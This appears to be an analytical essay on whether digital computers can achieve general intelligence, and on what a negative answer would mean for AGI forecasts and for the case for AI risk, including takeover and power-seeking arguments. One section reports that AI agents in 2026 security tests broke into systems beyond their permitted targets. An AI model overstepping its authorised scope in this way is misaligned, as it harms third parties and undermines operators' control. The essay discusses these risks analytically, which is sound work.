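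They argue separately that no training data could ever exist for practical, bodily intelligence. PYMNTS reports that robots running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. The robots evidently learned this skill from some kind of data. But it is only one skill, and one failure in 25 attempts would be poor for a human worker.

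### New uses and new questions

Roli and colleagues argued that an algorithm can't find genuinely new uses for things. Claude's chain of theta lifts looks like a new use for an old tool. They could answer that the idea was already implicit in what Claude had learned, since they don't count such discoveries as new. But every theorem is implicit in the axioms in that sense, so no human proof would count as new either. If they answer this way, we can't use their argument to predict which theorems a machine will prove.

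Jaeger's claim that organisms can judge which problems are relevant, and AI systems can't, is easier to test. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the October release, because these were so specific or went against what experts believed. They suspect that the model chose them. OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model was already doing part of what Jaeger thinks it can't do, though only within mathematics, a field people had already decided was worth pursuing.

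### Intractability after an AI-assisted surprise

Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that AI would almost certainly not resemble human thought for decades, and called existing systems "decoys". "Decoy" is a poor description of a machine-checked proof, because fluent writing doesn't affect whether a proof passes the check. Their prediction about resemblance could still be right, but then it isn't about AGI. A system might prove theorems in a way quite unlike a person, and the odd writing in OpenAI's manuscripts perhaps suggests that OpenAI's system does.

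One of the autumn's results also concerns the theory behind their argument. The *exponential time hypothesis* is a conjecture about the satisfiability problem with three variables per condition. It says that every method that always solves the problem must take at least about 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is some fixed number above zero. Most experts believed it. In late October, OpenAI published a method that takes roughly

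2^(n × log log n / √log n)

steps, leaving out some constants and smaller factors. Because log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, the method eventually beats 2^(cn) for every c, so the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that a Lean proof exists for a slightly weaker bound and that two outside researchers have written simpler proofs. The post considers it safe to assume that the hypothesis is dead.

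The practical effect is tiny. With logarithms to base 2, and still ignoring the constants, the fraction in the exponent is exactly 1 when n is 65,536, which is no better than checking every row of the truth table. At n = 2^64 the fraction is 0.75, which still means far too many steps to carry out.

The result also does not affect van Rooij's theorem, which relies on the weaker belief that NP-hard problems have no *polynomial-time* method. The new method is far slower than polynomial time. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* stresses that P versus NP remains open. But the result is a warning that experts can misjudge which problems are hard and how hard they are.

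### Arguments that made no prediction about performance

The objections from chaos and analogue computing are about how faithfully a digital computer can copy a brain. Systems like Claude and GPT-6 Astra aren't designed to copy one, so their successes don't affect those objections. Those successes do weaken the inference that if a digital computer can't copy a brain, it can't have general intelligence. Chirimuuta didn't draw that inference, because she allowed that digital networks might have an alien kind of intelligence.

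Even if the brain is a quantum computer, ordinary computers might be able to do the same things by other methods. In November the company Physical Superintelligence announced an AI-generated proof, checked in Lean, of a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2008. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* explains that, if the proof holds up, quantum computers can be exponentially faster only on problems with a suitable structure, at least when we measure speed by how many times a computer reads its input. People who think that quantum effects give brains a large advantage would then have to say what structure in everyday problems a quantum method could exploit.

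These results don't test Searle's Chinese room or integrated information theory, because both allow a machine to perform perfectly. But if Mogi's idea of "conscious supremacy" holds for some advanced abilities, then, as VanRullen suggests, unconscious systems should eventually reach a limit they can't pass. No such limit has appeared in mathematics so far, so if it is real, either it lies somewhere else or these systems are conscious.

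### What a finite record cannot show

The Gödel argument never implied that a machine can't prove the Riemann hypothesis. Lean's axioms turn out to be strong enough to prove it, but if they are consistent, there is still a Gödel sentence they can't prove.

No list of successes could refute the argument, because even a lookup table can hold the right answers to any finite list of problems. Even if a computer solved every problem anyone ever set it, people might still have an unlimited ability that no computer shares. For the same reason, nothing mathematicians write down in a finite time could prove that they have this ability.

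The successes do count against the stronger claim that ordinary mathematical discovery depends on non-computable insight. Penrose's argument limits general intelligence only if this claim is true. If it were, digital systems should have stalled well before research mathematics. A defender could say that Alpöge supplied the insight for the Riemann proof, but that is harder to say about results that one agent produced from one prompt, at least those that Lean has checked. Someone could still maintain that people use non-computable insight where computers use something else, but then mathematical discovery doesn't require that insight.

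A finite record also cannot prove that a system is fully general. If a system succeeds at all 300 tasks drawn at random from some range, we can be about 95% confident that it would fail at fewer than 1% of the tasks in that range, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. But this result is not evidence about tasks outside the range, and a perfect record in number theory is no evidence that a system could run a hospital. The same is true of people. We consider them generally intelligent because they have managed a wide variety of things, although nobody has tested them on everything.

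AI systems don't yet have such a varied record. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work and has a benchmark of paid work, GDPval. EconoTimes notes that the company reported no GDPval result for Astra, so even a score of 99.9% on the puzzle games doesn't show whether the model meets OpenAI's standard.

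## What a negative answer would do to timelines

Even if no classical digital computer can have general intelligence, another kind of machine might, since brains have it and seem to be physical systems. If one can, AGI would arrive later, on different hardware. AGI would be impossible only if every other kind of hardware failed too.

Which hardware could help depends on why digital computers fail:

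- If human minds do something non-computable, an ordinary quantum computer won't help, because it computes no function that a Turing machine can't. Engineers would have to use physics that nobody has found yet.
- If running a mind takes too much digital computation, a quantum or analogue machine might do it more cheaply. But if *finding* the program takes too long, as van Rooij and colleagues argue, new hardware probably won't help, since most experts think that quantum computers can't solve NP-hard problems quickly either.
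- If nobody can obtain an adequate model of a mind, a quantum computer is no better off, because it also needs a program. Living neurons might still work, since they do what neurons do without anyone having to describe it.
- If digital computers lack only consciousness, AGI isn't delayed at all.

A negative answer would apply only to systems that are digital throughout. If a single step in thinking needed non-digital hardware, engineers could build a device for that step, connect it to a data centre and run everything else on ordinary chips. Digital AI could also help with the research. The delay might be much shorter than if engineers had to start from scratch.

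### Quantum computers

A quantum computer would have to keep its qubits in superposition long enough to be useful. Perrier and Bennett point out that current hardware does this for microseconds to milliseconds, which is much shorter than the time an agent typically needs to act and observe the result. If a robot takes one second to reach for a cup and feel whether it has hold of it, a superposition would have to last a thousand to a million times longer than it does on current hardware to survive the whole movement.

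The standard remedy is error correction, which needs many extra qubits. In late 2024 Google reported that errors on its Willow chip became rarer as it used more qubits to protect each unit of information. But that test involved storing information, which is far less than running anything like an AI agent would require.

Developers would also need an algorithm for intelligence that runs much faster on a quantum computer. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, finds the right one of N possibilities in about √N steps. For a truth table with 2^300 rows, that is about 2^150 steps, or 10^45, which is still far too many to run. Anyone who thinks quantum computers are fast enough for intelligence but digital computers are not has to identify some part of thinking with a far larger quantum speed-up than Grover's algorithm gives.

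### Analogue and brain-like chips

Many chips that companies describe as brain-like are digital. Intel's Loihi chips, for example, imitate the way neurons fire in short pulses, but they calculate with 0s and 1s. An argument that classical digital computers can't have general intelligence also applies to these digital brain-like chips.

Engineers mostly want analogue chips to run the same kinds of neural network as digital chips while using less energy. That would make AI cheaper but wouldn't give it any ability that digital computers lack in principle.

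In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Hinton describes a more radical option. No two analogue chips are exactly alike, and a system could learn to use the peculiarities of its own chip, much as a brain uses its own cells. It could then run on very little power.

The obstacle to analogue AGI of this kind is learning. Today's networks learn by *backpropagation*, which works backwards from an error to calculate how each weight should change. This requires an accurate description of what the network does at every step, which nobody has for an analogue chip full of peculiarities. Hinton says backpropagation scales much better than any procedure found so far for analogue hardware. Analogue AGI would need a learning method that works at large scale without such a description.

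If someone found one, it could overcome an obstacle of energy or cost, but noise would probably still rule out non-computable abilities.

### Cultured neurons

In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, an Australian company, reported that about 800,000 human or mouse neurons in a dish learned to play a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrodes sent the neurons signals indicating the ball's position, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. The cultures got better with practice, though they still played badly.

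A human brain has about 100,000 times as many neurons. A culture with that many neurons would need something like blood vessels, because oxygen can't spread far through solid tissue. It would also need the right wiring, which in people depends on genes, a body and years of experience. Even if biologists managed all this, the culture might take as long to educate as a child.

Still, this is the hardest route to rule out. Chirimuuta leaves it open, as do Roli and colleagues, because neurons have whatever chemistry and self-maintenance the critics think digital chips lack. The main doubts are whether anyone could grow and teach a large culture of neurons, and whether we would call the result a machine.

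### Devices that use Penrose's physics

*Artificial General Intelligence, Noncomputability, and Dynamical Systems* starts from Penrose's argument against Turing machines and suggests building AGI from non-computable processes instead, perhaps as a network of many interacting agents.

The proposal is a mathematical framework, and no existing device implements it. One version relies on non-computable physics, which no experiment has found. Another relies on an "infinitary structure", but engineers have only finite material and time.

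Before anyone could build a Penrose-type machine, physicists would have to confirm Penrose's account of quantum collapse, and engineers would have to produce collapses on demand and turn the outcomes into correct answers. We can't easily predict when that would happen, because the physics may not exist. But we also have the least reason to think general intelligence needs this kind of hardware, because the case for it depends mainly on the argument from Gödel's theorem.

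### How AGI would spread on other hardware

Needing new hardware would also affect how quickly AGI could spread after it arrives. If a digital computer can run AGI, the first system could spread as quickly as a software update, because the chips to run it already exist. If AGI needs a different kind of machine, more of those machines would have to be built first.

Some made-up numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose AI companies have a million suitable digital chips, and each copy of an AGI needs 100 of them. The companies could run 10,000 copies almost immediately. Now suppose each copy instead needs one machine of a new kind, and that factories make 100 of these machines in the first year and double their output every year. They would have made 6,300 machines after six years and would reach 10,000 during the seventh. Huge investment could shorten this, but it is very unlikely to reduce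 it to a few days.

The other difference is copying, which is the main subject of Hinton's contrast between digital and analogue computing. A digital model is a list of numbers, and any suitable computer that loads the list runs exactly the same model. A model with 100 billion two-byte weights takes up 200 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under three minutes. Hinton calls such a model immortal because it survives the loss of any particular computer.

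Hinton calls an analogue system "mortal" if it depends on the peculiarities of its chip, because what it has learned is useless on another chip and disappears when its own chip breaks. It can pass on its knowledge only by teaching a new system, which has to practise producing the same outputs. He compares this to education, which he calls slow and painful.

Digital copies can also pool what they learn. Thousands of them can study different data and then average the changes to their weights, so that each copy benefits from what all the others saw. With 10,000 copies, one day of study adds up to about 27 years of experience, although overlaps between the lessons would reduce the benefit. Analogue systems can't do this, because a useful change to one chip may mean nothing on another. Hinton thinks this sharing is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person, and he concludes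 that digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge. (Chatbots also need vastly more text than any person reads, so this is an advantage in total knowledge and not in learning from a few examples.)

Whether a quantum AGI could be copied depends on how what it has learned is stored. Perrier and Bennett point out that if this were stored in an unknown quantum state, the no-cloning theorem would prevent the machine from replicating itself, and it couldn't simply read out its own program, edit it and write it back. But current quantum machine learning methods commonly adjust ordinary numbers that control the quantum operations. Anyone can copy those numbers, so a quantum AGI built this way could spread to every compatible quantum computer.

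Cultured neurons would be the hardest to copy, because two cultures with the same genes would still wire themselves differently, and each would have to be trained separately. An AGI made of neurons might therefore spread no faster than human experts do.

### Putting doubt about digital computers into a forecast

A person who isn't sure about the impossibility arguments can include that doubt in a forecast. Suppose, purely for illustration, that she gives a 10% chance that classical digital computers can't have general intelligence. If they can, she gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. If they can't, she gives 5%, because other hardware would have to be ready by then. Her overall probability is

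0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 5% = 54% + 0.5% = 54.5%

Her doubt reduces the forecast by only 5.5 percentage points. To lower the forecast to 30%, she would have to put the probability that the impossibility arguments are right at about 55%. She should also check that the 60% is conditional on digital computers being capable of AGI. If she had already lowered it because she doubted this, she would be counting the doubt twice.

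The possibility of using other hardware hardly affects this forecast, but it matters more over longer periods. Suppose her probabilities for 2100 are 90% if digital computers can have general intelligence and 50% if they can't. Her overall probability is then 86%, but it would be 81% if no other hardware could work either.

### Updating on what AI systems have done

The 10% should also change as evidence comes in. Suppose she thinks that AI systems as capable as today's had a probability of only 0.2 if digital computers can't have general intelligence, and 0.8 if they can. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of impossibility is

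(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 2.7%

If her other figures stay the same, her forecast for 2040 rises to 58.5%. (The same evidence would probably make her raise the 60% as well.)

Most of the disagreement will be about the 0.2. A critic who thinks that impressive but limited systems were fairly likely anyway might put it at 0.5, which leaves a 6.5% chance of impossibility. If the critic puts it at 0.8, the evidence does not change the estimate. Repeating the calculation for every new success would also be a mistake, because two results from the same model on similar problems are not independent, so the second should count for less.

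The update affects the four negative answers very differently. It doesn't change the probability of *consciousness only*, because computers would perform the same whether or not that answer is true. That answer doesn't belong in the 10%, and someone who is 50% sure that digital computers can't be conscious should still be 50% sure after any number of proofs.

The evidence counts against the claim that ordinary mathematical discovery needs *non-computable* insight, but not against claims about an idealised mathematician with unlimited time. It can also make *intractability* less likely, if that claim is about reaching human-level performance rather than resembling a human mind.

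If the negative answer rests on an *unobtainable model*, the strength of the evidence against it depends on which tasks systems succeed at. A system that proves a mathematical theorem is weak evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's argument, but one that ran a hospital well for ten years would be strong evidence.

To see the effect, we can split the 10% equally between an obstacle to all advanced reasoning and an obstacle only to dealing with complex, changing situations. The probabilities in the third column are again made up, and for the two obstacles they average 0.2, as before:

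| Possibility | Before | Probability of today's AI performance | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle to all advanced reasoning | 5% | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| Obstacle only to complex, changing situations | 5% | 0.35 | 2.4% |
| No obstacle | 90% | 0.8 | 97.3% |

The total chance of impossibility is still 2.7%, but nearly all of it now concerns complex situations, so more successes in mathematics would do little to reduce it further.

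### What forecasters say about "late" and "never"

A forecaster may give a late date for AGI because she expects slow progress or because she thinks AGI may be impossible. Most published forecasts don't separate these reasons.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts collected in April and May 2026 from a panel of AI experts and from superforecasters, who have unusually good records at forecasting. They were asked how likely it is that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it does. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

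Multiplying the experts' figures gives about a 20% chance by 2039. The overall probability reaches 50% when the dated forecast reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. If the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, that happens in about 2057. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate answers.

The remaining 20% includes AGI after 2100 and the possibility that most panelists won't agree that it exists, so it is not the probability of "never". The definition is also demanding, because the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and must cost no more than five times as much as a person to run. A digital system that could do all the work at ten times the cost of a person would not count.

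On the same curve, a 10% chance of "never" would move the 50% date by only about three years, from 2050 to 2053. The wording of a survey question can move the date much further. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers for AI Impacts. One group was asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and its combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. Another group was asked about every *occupation*, and its forecast reached 50% in 2116.

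AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the new dates as 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The gap was still 56 years, and AI Impacts doesn't know why it is so large. About 10% of the researchers it invited responded, and people at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

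We can't tell from these surveys how many researchers think AGI is impossible. In the 2023 survey, each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve called a *gamma distribution* to each set and averaged the curves. Such a curve always approaches 100%, so if someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will never happen, the fitted curve assigns that 30% to very late dates instead. Half the participants had to name the years when the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. This person could not give a correct year for 90%, because their probability never rises above 70%.

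*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Such surveys could easily undercount people who think AGI is impossible, since they are presumably less likely to work on AI.

### What surveys say about impossibility

A small survey from October 2026 by the news site Cybernews did offer "impossible" as an answer. Of the 103 researchers it asked, all of whom had published on AI or machine learning, four (3.9%) said that AGI cannot be achieved, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Even if the 103 were a random sample of AI researchers, the true share could be from about 1.5% to 10%.

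More than five times as many, 22.3%, said that AGI already exists. Cybernews had defined it as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not originally trained for. This is a much easier standard than the Forecasting Research Institute's.

The 3.9% is a share of people, not a probability. Each of the other 96% might still think there is a 5% or 10% chance that AGI is impossible, so the survey neither supports nor undermines the 10% in the worked example.

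The belief that today's *methods* are inadequate is far more common. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% said this about superintelligence. In an earlier survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to Lrytas' *DI mokslininkai skeptiškai vertina tai, kad šiuolaikiniai modeliai padės sukurti bendrąjį dirbtinį* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the accompanying report says that current systems struggle with long-term planning and cannot learn continuously. These criticisms are about how the systems are designed, and a better design could still run on digital chips.

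The same applies to the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who said in January 2026 that language models will never reach humanlike intelligence and that a completely different approach is needed (Fortune, 2026). His claim is about language models, though people sometimes cite it alongside Penrose's. It is compatible with AGI on a digital computer in the near future, if someone finds the right approach.

These results don't measure doubt about digital hardware. AI Impacts asked about "unaided machines" and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercially available "AI system", so an AGI made of neurons or qubits would count too.

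Individual forecasters sometimes explain why they give late dates some probability. The Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which leaves 25% for later dates or never. The post attributes dates after 2045 mainly to the possibility that its author is "fundamentally wrong about everything", and partly to respect for smart people who expect slower progress. A forecaster who took the impossibility arguments seriously could give a separate probability that they are correct, as in the worked example, and update it when relevant evidence appears.

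## What a negative answer would do to the case for concern

The best-known fear about AI is that machines better than people at everything will take over the world. If no digital computer can have general intelligence, that fear seems to lose its basis, at least until someone builds AGI on other hardware. But a machine can be dangerous without being good at everything. Computers have played chess better than any person since 1997, and chess programs still can't do anything else. A program as far ahead of people at breaking into computers could do enormous damage.

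### The argument for catastrophic risk

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the argument in six premises about what will happen by 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | What the machines need |
|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve | Great ability in some fields, planning and a broad knowledge of the world |
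| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | Planning that makes them more useful |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | No particular ability |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together do over a trillion dollars of damage | Planning and great ability in some fields |
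| 5. This goes so far that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | Enough abilities between them to win control and keep it |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | None (this is a judgement about value) |

Only premise 5 comes close to requiring full human generality. Carlsmith says that the systems in premise 1 need not be AGI. His examples of tasks that bring power include scientific research, hacking, persuasion and military strategy. Several narrower systems that together do one of these tasks would count. He accepts that some systems that meet this standard would be too weak to threaten humanity.

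A low standard makes premise 1 easier to defend but premise 5 harder to defend. A system that is excellent at hacking and little else might do a trillion dollars of damage, but to control the world permanently, machines would also have to keep power stations running, replace worn-out chips and deal with human resistance. An impossibility argument is therefore most likely to succeed against premise 5. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists Landgrebe and Smith's book as a challenge to premise 1, but he takes that premise to be about systems powerful enough to disempower humanity.

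In 2021 Carlsmith gave premise 1 a probability of about 65% and put the overall risk at about 5%, which he later raised to over 10%. His 5% estimate implies a probability of about 7.7% for the other five premises together, given the first. Someone who agreed with him about those five but gave premise 1 only 10% would put the overall risk at about 0.8%. Carlsmith thinks giving premise 1 less than 10% would be "weirdly confident".

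His figures leave out other ways that AI could cause a catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) separates scenarios in which AI systems pursue their own goals, which typically assume AGI or something beyond it, from accidents and misuse, which don't. It gives the example of a program for designing medicines, which had no general intelligence. Researchers showed in 2022 that people could easily repurpose the program to propose thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than known ones.

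The impossibility arguments also bear on some dangerous abilities more than others. An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, so a developer can train a system on as many attempts as they like, as with mathematical proofs. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can model complex systems adequately, this would limit hacking very little, persuasion more, because people are complex systems, and long-term political planning most. Biology falls somewhere in between, since a program may be able to predict the shape of a protein without being able to predict an epidemic.

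### Whether capable systems would seek power

People can reject Carlsmith's argument without thinking AGI is impossible. The forum post *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* sorts the reasons for not worrying about superintelligence into five groups: it won't happen, it couldn't take over, it wouldn't want to, people will make it safe in time, or a takeover would be good. In a UK poll that the post cites, 34% of those who put the risk below 1% said AI wouldn't be able to defeat humanity, and 35% said it wouldn't want to.

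Thorstad argues that nobody has shown that AI systems would want to disempower humanity. The usual reason for expecting this is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so systems with many different goals will seek it. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his goals too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For premise 5 to be true, some systems would have to want power so much that they would accept humanity's disempowerment to get it.

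Much of the evidence that training can produce the wrong goals comes from simple systems. One program, rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that language models would make such crude mistakes, since they have learned a lot about what people value. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

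This objection doesn't depend on what a machine is made of, so it applies to an AGI built from neurons as well as to a digital one.

### AI agents that broke into real systems

Thorstad wrote before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation during security tests. The agents didn't need general intelligence for this, because breaking into a computer takes technical skill and persistence, and current systems have plenty of both.

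The incidents show that AI agents can cause unintended harm well before they can do everything people do. They also weaken Thorstad's use of the GPT-4o conversation. A model's answer to a moral question is evidence about what it can say, but during a long task an agent may do something it would have condemned if asked.

However, the incidents are only weak evidence for the later premises of Carlsmith's argument. The agents were already trying to break into something, because the companies were testing their hacking skills, but they went beyond the permitted targets. That falls far short of trying to control humanity, and people could still stop the agents.

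### The deflationary position

Landgrebe and Smith think worries about a takeover rest on a mistake. In their 2026 paper, they dismiss as hyperbole the idea that people are building the tools of their own destruction. Mind Matters' *New Routledge Book on AI* (2023) quotes a summary of their earlier book, according to which AI can still do a great deal of good, but systems that are more powerful than humans or able to "will" a takeover are impossible.

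If the argument about complex systems is right, it is a serious objection to premise 5. A society is a complex system that reacts to attempts to control it, and machines that couldn't cope with its reactions would probably not stay in control for long. But even if no machine can match people at everything, it doesn't follow that no machine can be more powerful than people in a way that matters. For example, an engineered virus could kill millions of people without anyone having a good model of society.

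Whether a machine can "will" anything may not matter either. A computer virus has no will, but it is hard to get rid of if it copies itself faster than people can delete it. Carlsmith's argument requires only that a system behave enough like a planner that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as one. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models, such as language models, can run on a computer. They would need to show that no partial model can produce dangerous planning, and the argument that nobody can model a whole mind doesn't show this.

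The deflationary position also includes a claim about policy. Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech, in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts" the governance of digital technology. Tess Malone, also of Georgia Tech, wrote a summary of the paper that recommends specific rules for each field, so that doctors would regulate medical AI, for example, and lawyers would handle AI and copyright. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues make a milder complaint in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They think people disagree too much about what AGI means for it to be a good goal, and their case doesn't depend on AGI being impossible.

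Rules for each field have advantages. For example, a doctor is much more likely than a general AI regulator to notice that a diagnostic program misses a rare disease. But an agent that breaks into computers doesn't stay within one field. If a company sells it as a programming assistant and it damages a hospital's records, the medical regulator may have had no say over it beforehand. Someone also has to be responsible for what a system can do before anyone chooses a use for it.

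Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy, is an empirical question. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that predictions of doom influence funding and shift governance towards speculative long-term risks. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for parts of this claim. Critics say, for instance, that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI companies. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. More money for AI could also pay for work on present and future harms.

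*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi that tested the effect on individuals. Participants who encountered stories about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about current harms. This is good evidence that people can worry about both, but it doesn't settle what happens in a government office, where time spent on one problem is unavailable for others.

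The argument that AGI is a distraction is separate from the argument that it is impossible. If AGI is possible, the fact that it distracts people wouldn't make it safe. Preparing for it is mostly wasted effort if it is impossible, whether or not it distracts anyone.

### A doubter who wants to slow AI down

Heninger agrees with much of what Landgrebe and Smith believe about machines but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about policy. In the AI Impacts post where he doubts that AGI is possible, he puts his probability of doom at maybe 3% but still wants to slow AI development.

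He separates AGI from what he calls *transformative AI*, meaning AI that could pose an existential threat. He thinks killing everyone would be very hard, but easier than replicating everything that people do or might do. A system might do it by making an existing danger worse, for example by hacking nuclear arsenals or engineering viruses. Accidents worry him most. He thinks people slightly underrate misuse and overrate the threat from systems that pursue goals of their own.

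The 3% is a gut feeling, and it is higher than his arguments alone would suggest, because he allows for their being wrong. Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose he is 90% confident in arguments that imply a 0.5% risk, and thinks the risk is 25% if they fail. The overall risk is then

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 25% = 0.45% + 2.5% ≈ 3%

More than four-fifths of the total comes from the possibility that he is mistaken. Anyone who relies on an impossibility argument is in a similar position, because someone 95% sure of it still has to consider the 5% chance that it is wrong.

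Heninger calculates that a 1% chance of AI killing everyone amounts to 80 million deaths on average, and a 3% chance to 240 million. He doesn't think averages are the best guide, because humanity could recover from losing 1% of its people but not from extinction. For comparison, he cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk, which are about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear weapons and about 1 in 30 for new diseases. He thinks governments should treat AI like other technologies with risks between 0.1% and 10%, by regulating it strictly and considering bans.

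Heninger adds that if his doubts about AGI are right, people also give up less by slowing down. If AI is unlikely to become powerful enough to kill everyone, it is also unlikely to bring about a utopia. This argument works for benefits that only AGI could bring, but less well for ordinary ones, because a program that never becomes AGI might still help to find a new antibiotic, and people could die if it were delayed. He replies that people who want better medicines could work on medicines directly.

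He wrote all this well before the results of 2026, and at the time he expected AI to have little material effect on most people's lives. Systems have since become far more capable, which makes it more likely that slowing them would give up benefits and that they could do serious harm. His low rating of goal-directed systems is harder to assess, because the 2026 incidents were accidents in the sense that nobody wanted them, but the systems involved were agents that planned and carried out attacks.

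### What each negative answer would change

The negative answers have different effects on different risks:

| Negative answer | Loss of control | Misuse | Accidents | Moral status of AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-computability | Less likely only if taking power needs the non-computable ability | Remains | Remain | Weaker case if experience needs the same process, as Penrose thinks |
| Intractability | Less likely if taking power needs a human-like mind | Remains | Remain | Human-like experience unlikely, simpler kinds possible |
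| Unobtainable model | Lasting control of society much less likely, damage from hacking about as likely | Remains | More likely if people rely on machines in unfamiliar situations | Human-like experience unlikely, simpler kinds possible |
| Consciousness only | As likely as before | Remains | Remain | No feelings to protect |

Misuse would remain a danger even if digital computers can't have general intelligence, because the person misusing a system can supply what it lacks. If a program can design a poison but can't plan an attack, the attacker can do the planning. AGI would make this danger worse, since it could do the whole job for someone with no skill. Ruling out AGI would therefore protect people more against unskilled attackers than against skilled ones.

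Landgrebe and Smith's argument makes accidents more worrying. If machines can never deal reliably with new situations, every power grid or hospital that depends on them will eventually face one they handle badly. The outages that Landgrebe and Smith blame on AI-written code are an example. On their view, the danger comes from people trusting machines too much, and high scores on familiar tasks encourage that trust.

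If digital computers lack only consciousness, the danger of losing control of them hardly changes. Mogi suspects that unconscious systems are more likely to end up with the wrong goals if developers train them on tasks that people do consciously. VanRullen mentions this suggestion, but nobody has shown it is true.

The consciousness-only answer matters more than the others for moral status. Many people think that a being's interests count morally because it can suffer or enjoy things. If digital computers can't do either, then on this view deleting a program harms nobody, even if it outputs pleas to keep running. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that people may grant AI systems moral standing they don't deserve, and a company could exploit this by making its product seem hurt when a customer cancels.

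But experience may not be the only ground for moral concern. Carlsmith mentions that planning and an understanding of the world might themselves be grounds, or might tend to accompany whatever the real grounds are. If having plans that others can frustrate is enough to have interests, an unconscious system could have them.

The opposite mistake, believing that digital systems can't suffer when they can, could be worse, because the harm grows with every copy and a company can run thousands of copies at once. Building AGI from living neurons would make the question of suffering more urgent, because most arguments against digital consciousness don't apply to neurons. It wouldn't obviously be safer for people either. Carlsmith says his general warning about creating agents much more intelligent than humans also applies to new biological agents.

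### How far any machine can predict

Some stories about superintelligence assume almost unlimited foresight. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes one in which a confined machine says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation. This starts a chain of events that ends, exactly as planned, with factories able to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls such arguments ridiculous, because at some point the chain would depend on something chaotic.

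Pinball shows why more intelligence wouldn't help. Suppose each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by five, and a machine has measured the position to a thousandth of a millimetre. After six or seven bounces, the uncertainty is as large as the ball. A measurement a million times more precise would extend the prediction by only eight or nine bounces. The error comes from the measurement, so a more intelligent machine with the same measurement couldn't remove it.

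AI Impacts contrasts pinball with noughts and crosses, which most people already play perfectly, and with chess, where it turned out to be possible to play much better than the best humans. A superintelligent machine would have a large advantage only in activities like chess. Because weather is chaotic, the machine couldn't forecast it in detail more than about ten days ahead, and markets may be chaotic too.

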